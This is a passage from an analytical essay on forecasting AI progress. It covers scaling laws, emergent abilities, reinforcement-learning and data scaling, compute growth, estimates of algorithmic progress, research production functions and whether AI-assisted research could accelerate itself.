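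*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found the same weakness with DeepMind's data. The formula described the runs well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs grew. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which had smaller extrapolation errors in most of the paper's comparisons. The original law is therefore no longer the best available, but it is still the easiest way to see how the inputs interact.

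The constants also depend on the text and the method. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), DeepMind's analyses recommended 40 billion parameters for one collection of web text and 73 billion for another, both at Gopher's compute budget. Part of that gap may come from the faulty fit, because the first figure relies on it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to diffusion models, which generate text differently, and found that they need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text for the best result. In the shorthand P = f(compute, data, effort, date), a scaling law describes how performance depends on compute and data for one method at one date.

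### Why developers no longer follow the law

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio barely changes with the size of the budget, because the scaling law's exponents for parameters and data are nearly equal. But a company that expects millions of people to use a model also has to pay for running it, and generating each token takes compute roughly in proportion to the model's size.

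Developers therefore train smaller models on much more text, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. According to the corrected formula, a model with 36 billion parameters, half the optimum for Gopher's budget, can still reach a loss of 1.974 if it is trained on about 3.3 trillion tokens, or 93 per parameter. Training it takes 26% more compute than training the optimal-size model, but each answer then takes about half as much.

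Two models trained with the same compute can have different losses because one company cared more about running costs, which complicates forecasting. For the same compute, smaller models are also trained on more text, so the supply runs out sooner.

### From loss to task scores

Users care about whether a model can do their task rather than about its loss, so a forecaster also needs a curve that predicts task scores from loss. This curve is much less reliable than the one that predicts loss from compute and data.

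Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the two steps together on models of 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. It first used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and data. It then ran a backtest, fitting an S-shaped curve from loss to score using only the weaker models and checking the curve's predictions against the stronger ones.

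For average scores on large benchmarks, the typical forecast error was 6 percentage points when the stronger models had ten times the compute. Over half of the individual tasks had errors below 10%, but some had far larger ones, especially multiple-choice tasks. Errors on single tasks partly cancel out in an average, which helps explain why the averages were forecast more accurately.

The curve was also little help in predicting when scores would begin to rise if all the weaker models were close to guessing. When it worked, it could produce the kind of conditional forecast Brundage had asked for. Epoch AI predicted that models would pass the human level of 80% on the BIG-Bench benchmark at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations, with a roughly 90% chance by 5 × 10²⁶. The forecast doesn't give a date, since that depends on when somebody pays for the compute.

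### Sudden gains

Some scores barely change as training compute grows, then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task.

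Another of their cases shows how a flat score can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the model's design or training, and suggested trying a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later beat chance after training with about eight times as much compute.

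Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
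|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 20% to 50% is a large improvement, but it barely increases the share of fully correct answers. A further rise to 80% then looks like a breakthrough, even though the number of wrong digits falls steadily throughout.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. The jumps disappeared when they scored answers by the number of wrong digits, and with more test questions, even the small models got some answers fully right. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, which give no partial credit. One requires an exact match, and the other marks a multiple-choice answer as correct only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. The jumps also disappeared when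 they rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gives to the options.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this. They found that loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks was already falling in models that scored near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't account for why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly improve, and simple classification tasks also show jumps. The LaMDA result weakens the point about classification.

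Later work suggests that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on certain tasks improved only once the pre-training loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small models trained on addition from different random starting points, and found that their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure. A forecaster would have to predict the probability that a training run acquires such a skill. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point. The two 2025 studies used small models, so they don't show how common real jumps are in large ones.

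The scoring rule probably explains most of the published cases of sudden improvement. The jump is still real for someone using the model, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer's argument is useful to forecasters mainly as a guide to what to measure. Anyone who had tracked GPT-3's accuracy per digit could have predicted the improvement. This is harder for a job like managing a project, where there is no agreed way to measure partial success.

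### Laws for single tasks

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to improve the second step by replacing the general loss with the loss on the task itself. They predict this task loss from model and data size, then predict the score from it. This removes one source of error, since a model can get better at predicting ordinary web pages without getting better at predicting the answers to exam questions.

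Performance on many tasks doesn't follow a simple curve as models scale up. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

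Small changes in the setup could also reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. RedPajama looked better on a test of conversational question answering when they measured loss on web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on code. One research group found an irregular trend on a test of common sense and another found a clean one, partly because they gave the models different numbers of answer choices.

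The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues say better techniques might overcome some of the difficulties. The figure is consistent with Epoch AI's backtests, in which average scores were fairly predictable but scores on single tasks often weren't. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to research from 2025 which found that loss tracks capability across changes in a model's size and design, as long as the training text stays the same. Companies rarely keep that text the same from one generation of models to the next, and outsiders usually don't know what it contains.

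This is awkward for Brundage's aim of warning workers about particular tasks, because scaling laws work best for broad averages.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, like pre-training, now takes a lot of compute. In this stage, a model attempts problems, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The reward may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute, and OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures and sets out to find a scaling law for this stage.

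They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R₀ is the score before this training, R_max is the ceiling the score approaches, and C is the reinforcement-learning compute. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and k determines how steeply the score rises. In one comparison, k was about 2 for the researchers' preferred method. At that value, a run reaches 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

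In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000, and the results stayed close to the prediction. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about two percentage points.

The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, which few outside the large companies could afford. It also shows why forecasting from small runs is risky. Giving the model more room to think and using larger training batches each slowed early progress but raised the ceiling on performance. A method can therefore look worse in a small run and do better in a large one. More precise arithmetic in one part of an early version raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, although it made little difference to that model after the other improvements. A much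 larger model passed the small one's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so pre-training affects what this later stage can achieve.

Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions mainly on unseen problems from the same collection as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested predictions on other subjects. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on maths and another on maths and programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and predicted performance up to step 350, by which point training had used nearly twice as much compute. The predictions were good for maths and for average scores, but much less reliable for programming and planning.

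Cheng and colleagues also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so the early results didn't show which would fit later results better. The maths-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on maths and programming levelled off. Brundage's projection for AlphaGo had the same weakness, since it depended on which part of the hardware curve he extended.

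Neither study predicted results at more than about three times the compute used for fitting. If companies increase this kind of compute tenfold between models, a forecaster has to extrapolate much further than either study tested.

### Inference compute

Developers can also increase inference compute by letting a model think longer or try several times. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on the BoxNet puzzle task. Before reinforcement learning, their model solved 3.8% of the problems in one attempt and 34.0% at least once in 1,024 attempts.

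If every problem had a 3.8% chance of success on each attempt, 1,024 attempts would solve practically all of them. The actual share solved was much lower because the problems vary greatly in difficulty. The model succeeded occasionally on about a third of them and almost never on the rest, so extra attempts help almost exclusively with that third.

Reinforcement learning on maths raised the scores to 9.9% for one attempt and 51.0% for 1,024. On most maths benchmarks, however, it raised the score for one attempt but lowered the score for 1,024. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training makes a model concentrate on fewer ways of solving a problem, which usually helps but sometimes removes the one that would have worked. The gain from training can therefore depend on how much inference compute the tester allows, so a forecast should specify both the training and the inference compute. Jones's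 trade-off between training and search in Hex is a simpler example.

Repeated attempts are also useful only if there is a way to recognise the right answer. A model can make a thousand attempts at a program with little risk if a set of tests checks each one, but somebody would have to read a thousand business plans to find a good one.

### Where the data come from

The data term in the scaling law has a different meaning in each domain, because people get the data in different ways.

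Most of the text that language models learn from already exists, and people add to it slowly. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. Their 90% range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 47,000 times the compute used to train Gopher. At 93 tokens per parameter, training on all 300 trillion tokens would take about a fifth of that compute.

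AlphaGo Zero generated all of its own games, so its supply of data depended on compute rather than on a fixed stock. Language models can similarly learn from their own attempts at maths and programming problems through reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers, but somebody still has to supply the problems. Khatri and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on about 53,000 maths problems. They dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time, because it learned little more from them.

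Robots learn largely from demonstrations, which people usually record by operating a physical machine. Fanqi Lin and colleagues measured a scaling law for this kind of learning in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in new places and with new objects improved with the number of different places and objects in the training data, roughly following a power law like the one in the language formula. More demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. For two simple tasks, four people could collect enough data in an afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time in unfamiliar surroundings.

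That is encouraging for any single task, but each new task needs its own demonstrations. It also means the total number of demonstrations is a poor measure of D, since a thousand recordings from one kitchen may be less useful than a hundred from a hundred different kitchens.

In biology, the limit depends on what the model has to predict. Machines can read protein sequences cheaply, and public databases hold enormous numbers of them, but working out a protein's shape in the laboratory is much slower. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts these shapes from sequences, on roughly 170,000 known structures that researchers had accumulated over decades. For other questions, such as how a new drug affects patients, each data point may require an experiment or a clinical trial, which faster chips do little to speed up.

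A forecaster can therefore use the form of the language formula in another domain, but needs a new estimate of how fast the amount of data, D, can grow there. If text is scarce, a developer might pay people to write more or rely more on problems with checkable answers. Compute can grow for years without much effect on performance when the data has to come from experiments that are slow to run.

### How fast the inputs are growing

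In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, the hundredfold increase in the earlier table takes about 3.3 years. That increase would lower the avoidable part of the loss (everything above E) by 56%, provided the developer can find over nine times as much text.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money also pays for running models and for experiments, so spending doesn't show how much compute went into training any one model.

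The supply of chips is growing more slowly, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Leading companies can grow faster than the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their combined use grew fourfold each year while the total grew 2.5-fold, a share of 25% would reach 100% in about three years. Their growth has to slow before then unless the supply speeds up, and a forecast that extends the past rate would miss this.

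Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Running a model also depends on a chip's memory and on how quickly chips can exchange data. Both have improved, so counting arithmetic operations alone understates the growth in inference capacity.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI opened its Colossus 1 data centre. The largest site is now Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. At that growth rate, the record would have been at the Huawei site's level a little over two years earlier, around the time Colossus 1 opened.

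## How performance depends on research effort

Researchers can count tokens and arithmetic operations, but they have no standard unit for effort and use the word for different things. It can mean the work people put into one task, or the expertise and tuning they build into a system, such as AlphaGo's hand-made Go features. It can also mean the methods the whole field has accumulated, which the date represents in the shorthand P = f(compute, data, effort, date).

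METR has estimated how much work it takes to improve performance on a single task, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and used an AI model to estimate the work behind each improvement. Both approaches gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR calls the figure very uncertain.

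At that rate, the 33-fold gain would take about 350 steps of 1% and 5,600 hours, or around three years of full-time work. The early steps were probably easier, so this estimate may be too high. Most of the hours went into ideas that failed, and nobody could count those hours from the published record. Headcounts, such as the 15 to 20 people on the AlphaGo team, are an even cruder measure of effort because they leave out how long each person worked.

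Gains from tuning can be mistaken for gains from a better method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) discusses two procedures for adjusting a network's parameters, SGD and the newer, more complex Adam. It cites work that found very little difference between them for training Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, once SGD was well tuned. Researchers had long believed that SGD was inherently worse for this purpose. Anyone who had compared Adam with badly tuned SGD would have credited Adam with a gain that tuning SGD could have provided.

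### Holding performance fixed

Researchers measure the field's shared knowledge indirectly, by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much compute the best available method needs to reach it. They call the fall in that amount over time algorithmic progress.

Katja Grace used a rougher version of this idea in her 2013 study of six domains, from which Brundage took the estimate that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. For chess and Go, she estimated from published results how many Elo points a doubling of hardware adds, then credited software with the rest of the improvement. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, note that she considered her figures optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast.

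Running old and new software on the same machine gives a cleaner comparison. Hernandez and Brown describe such a test for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation that businesses use for planning. On 1,892 problems, commercial programs became about 500,000 times as fast in 20 years, while hardware improved about 1,500-fold. The benchmark's designer headed a company that sells such a program, so he had a reason to show large gains.

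Hernandez and Brown did the same for image recognition. Their target was the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images in a benchmark called ImageNet. They trained newer networks from scratch, mostly with public code, and stopped counting when each one matched AlexNet. The compute needed was

compute per image × images per pass × number of passes through the training set

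By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same performance, with 22 times fewer passes over the training data and half as much compute per pass. The compute required had halved every 16 months. Hardware improved about 11-fold over the same period, at the traditional rate. Combined, the two gains made AlexNet's performance roughly 480 times cheaper to reach.

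The 44-fold figure depends on details of the comparison. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly a network's parameters change. This often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four, but did not meaningfully change their final accuracy.

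In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of published language models from 2012 to 2023, rather than retraining models. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, falling 2.8-fold each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

### Estimates from 2 to 60 times a year

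Newer estimates cover a much wider range. *Price of Progress* (2025), as quoted in the forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, put the gain at about threefold a year. It compared prices of open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold from capability scores they derived by combining benchmarks. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16- to 60-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a personal best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50.

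| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and Besiroglu's 2024 paper | pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *Price of Progress* | prices of open models | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | capability scores from combined benchmarks | about 6-fold |
| MIRI | cheapest models to reach each level, 2023–2025, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold |
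| Epoch AI | all training, best guess | 10-fold |

Several of these figures measure different things. The early language estimates cover only pre-training, while MIRI's also includes everything developers do afterwards, such as teaching a model to reason. MIRI also based its trend on the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. This measures how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it for the first time because they can train on a stronger model's answers.

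Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. That is a 33-fold saving only if BERT's own training compute is excluded, and DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for forecasting when a capability will need little compute, but less useful for predicting how far the leading laboratories could get with a fixed amount of compute. Some studies tried to exclude models like DistilBERT and still found very fast progress, so copying doesn't explain all of it.

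The statistical evidence is also weak, because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide a long series. Many of the trend lines therefore pass through only a few models, and one implied a 30,000-fold gain per year. Ho and Besiroglu's approach needs less data per capability level, but it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

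Some of the improvement over time that these studies call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but Epoch AI points out that the two models' designs don't differ enough to make that believable. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate examples aimed at particular skills, and spend billions of dollars on data.

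Several sources give estimates near threefold a year, but their agreement is weak evidence for any one rate because they rest on different kinds of evidence. The forum essay lists the 8-month halving time from 2024, which describes pre-training compute; *Price of Progress*, which is based on prices; and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

### Gains that depend on scale

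Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everybody. Ho and colleagues, for example, describe capability as a straight line:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, and k and b are constants. They assume that new methods raise b. This moves the line up, so a hobbyist and a large laboratory save the same proportion of their compute. If new methods raise k instead, the line gets steeper, and the proportion saved grows with the amount of compute.

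Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small Transformers and LSTMs, a type of network that Transformers replaced. They also removed newer components from a Transformer to measure how much each one helped. Most saved less than half of the compute. Switching from an LSTM to a modern Transformer with all the components reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, less than the factor of 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

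The compute advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change in method | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
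| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text instead of Kaplan's | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes combined | 2.6-fold |
| All of these together | about 3,360-fold |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. The 22,000-fold gain estimated in 2024 is still 6.5 times as large as this total. Better data or the many smaller innovations that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test may explain the difference.

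If this is right, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who keep using one modern design while their compute grows at its historical rate. The design's advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. Both comparisons are correct, but a forecaster needs the second to estimate how much next year's methods will improve on today's.

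It also means progress differs between Brundage's states of the art. For models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, better methods could give a total gain of only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. Someone using a small machine would have seen much slower algorithmic progress than a large laboratory did, even though both could read the same papers.

The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ operations to the scale that matters. Researchers have also tuned LSTMs much less than Transformers, and with more work LSTMs might scale better. Epoch AI adds that capabilities rose in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains come from scale.

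Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research suggesting that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. If so, a shortage of compute would also slow the discovery of new methods. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to train large models. With a fixed supply of compute, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller models, though we can't tell from past data how many they would find.

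### Effective compute

Many forecasters combine methods and machines into one number, called effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency since a base year × training compute

If methods have become three times as efficient since the base year, 10²⁵ operations count as 3 × 10²⁵ operations of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018. Raw compute grew 300,000-fold, so better methods contributed the remaining factor of 25.

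The measure is convenient for economic models such as Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which uses it to convert spending into capability when simulating AI's effects on the economy. Hardware research makes the next chips cheaper or faster, while better software gets more out of every chip already in use.

Effective compute can also be used to check estimates of algorithmic progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of its training compute, or 15 points for ten times the compute. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. If efficiency and compute are interchangeable, effective compute must have grown by a factor of e^(14/6.5), or about 8.6, each year.

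How much of the 8.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute comes from better methods depends on how quickly training compute grew. If training compute grew fourfold a year, methods improved 2.2-fold, and if it hardly grew, they improved by nearly 8.6-fold. Good public figures on training compute are scarce after 2024, and the scores are consistent with either case. The slope of 6.5 may also be too steep, because models with more compute tend to be newer and use better methods. If so, effective compute has grown more than 8.6-fold a year.

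In a single number, a tenfold gain from more chips counts the same as a tenfold gain from better maths data, although the better data may not improve a model's writing at all. If a method's benefit depends on scale, no single efficiency multiplier describes it. The measure also leaves out the first time a system does something new, since researchers can track the resources a capability requires only once somebody has reached it. Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities probably accounted for more progress than efficiency gains.

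### A production function for research

Effective compute describes the results of research but not the work that produced them. For that, economists use a production function, a formula that relates output to the inputs used. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied a standard one to AI:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, such as papers, patents or benchmark results. K is computing capacity, L is the number of workers, and A is productivity, which covers everything else. Douglas and Verstyuk calculated K from investment in computers in the United States, falling hardware prices and depreciation, and assumed that AI research used a constant share of that capacity. For L they used the number of American computer systems analysts and computer scientists, a much broader group than AI researchers.

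They set labour's exponent at 0.8 and gave the remaining 0.2 to computing, based on labour's share of income rather than a fit to the history of AI. Pay makes up about 80% of value added in American research and development organisations, and an input's share of income equals its exponent if employers buy inputs in competitive markets and combine them efficiently.

| Change in one input | Effect on research output |
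|---|---|
| Twice the compute | 15% more |
| 32 times the compute | 100% more |
| Half the compute | 13% less |
| Twice the people | 74% more |
| Half the people | 43% less |

The second row explains why the numbers of AI papers and patents grew slowly. If compute doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years. With labour and productivity constant, output then doubles over the decade, because 32^0.2 is 2. This matches the long-run growth in papers and patents. Each doubling of compute adds little output in this model, but compute was still the main source of growth because it increased so much.

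Benchmark results rose much faster. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets, much as a stock market index combines share prices. It rises when somebody beats a record, and rises more when the improvement is large or the benchmark is popular. New benchmarks enter the index as old ones saturate. The index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, so it grew 10- to 16-fold in a decade instead of twofold. Patents grew just as fast after 2012.

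Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that the measures may differ. General improvements in software efficiency, for example, may help people set benchmark records more than they help them publish papers. Doubling the number of patents also has a clear meaning, but what it means to double benchmark performance depends on the units. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of output too, because a field can publish twice as many papers without learning twice as much.

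Their other main explanation is that AI has taken a growing share of all computing. They note that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. This sixfold increase in 12 years is too small to explain the gap. On top of compute that already doubles every two years, it would make output double about every seven years.

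They also cite evidence that the training compute of milestone models doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022. If all AI computing had grown that fast, output would have doubled every 2.5 years, just as the index did. But compute for a single model can grow faster than the total when companies devote a larger share of their machines to one training run. Growth in the number or productivity of researchers could explain the rest of the index's growth, and with only a few decades of data there is no good way to choose between these explanations.

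### When AI systems do the research

A production function like this one treats labour and compute as separate inputs, but AI systems can now do some of the labour. A company can therefore buy research effort by running more copies of a model, and a better model makes further research more productive. The rate at which methods improve then depends partly on P itself, so the date in the shorthand no longer stands only for what people have learned.

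The effect depends on whether labour can replace compute. Suppose AI systems increased the research workforce a thousandfold while the compute available for experiments stayed the same. In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, output would grow about 250-fold. But if every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to test ideas, output wouldn't grow, because the new researchers would have none for their experiments.

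Their formula gives labour a lot of weight, since it implies that about three times as many researchers could make up for losing 99% of the compute. That is hard to believe, because AI companies test most ideas by running them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

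Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces compute from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of the two, but the results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

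Companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't directly measure how much faster progress has become. If the 26% refers to working time and the rest of the work takes as long as before, the same staff could produce at most about 35% more.

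Other figures also show rapid growth, but most measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. A chart shared by Willison (2026), a software developer, shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* measured how often contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that would have taken very high effort. They did so on about 2% of working days at first and about 8% a year later. None of these figures measures how many of the changes led to better models.

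The NanoGPT contest is a more direct test because it measures results in the same units for people and machines. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, and the models made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply but made almost no progress after the first few thousand dollars, while further human work kept producing improvements.

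*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that can make only easy improvements to a robot that can pick only the low apples. A company using such an agent for the first time may see rapid improvement until the easy gains run out. Forecasters who extrapolate from that early pace will overestimate later progress, unless better agents can make harder improvements or new methods create more easy ones.

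### Whether progress can feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. Two of them explain in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they study the question in order to forecast capabilities. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

r × e × s > 1

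- r is the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
- e is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- s is the number of index points gained for each unit increase in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so r is 1. They take s to be 6.5, the same as the slope for training compute. The condition then requires e to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

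To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume the older model gave researchers no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so r × e × s is about 0.56 and the acceleration doesn't sustain itself.

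Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4% per point. Self-reports are a poor basis for either number, since an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

Feedback can still be important when the result is below 1. Each improvement in methods raises research effort a little, which produces a smaller improvement, and so on. At 0.56, the total is 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + ..., or about 2.3. If the feedback stayed that strong, algorithmic progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, but it would stop accelerating.

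The verdict also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Keeping the other assumptions the same gives a different threshold for each estimate.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.63 | 9.4% |
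| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 2.10 | 7.3% |

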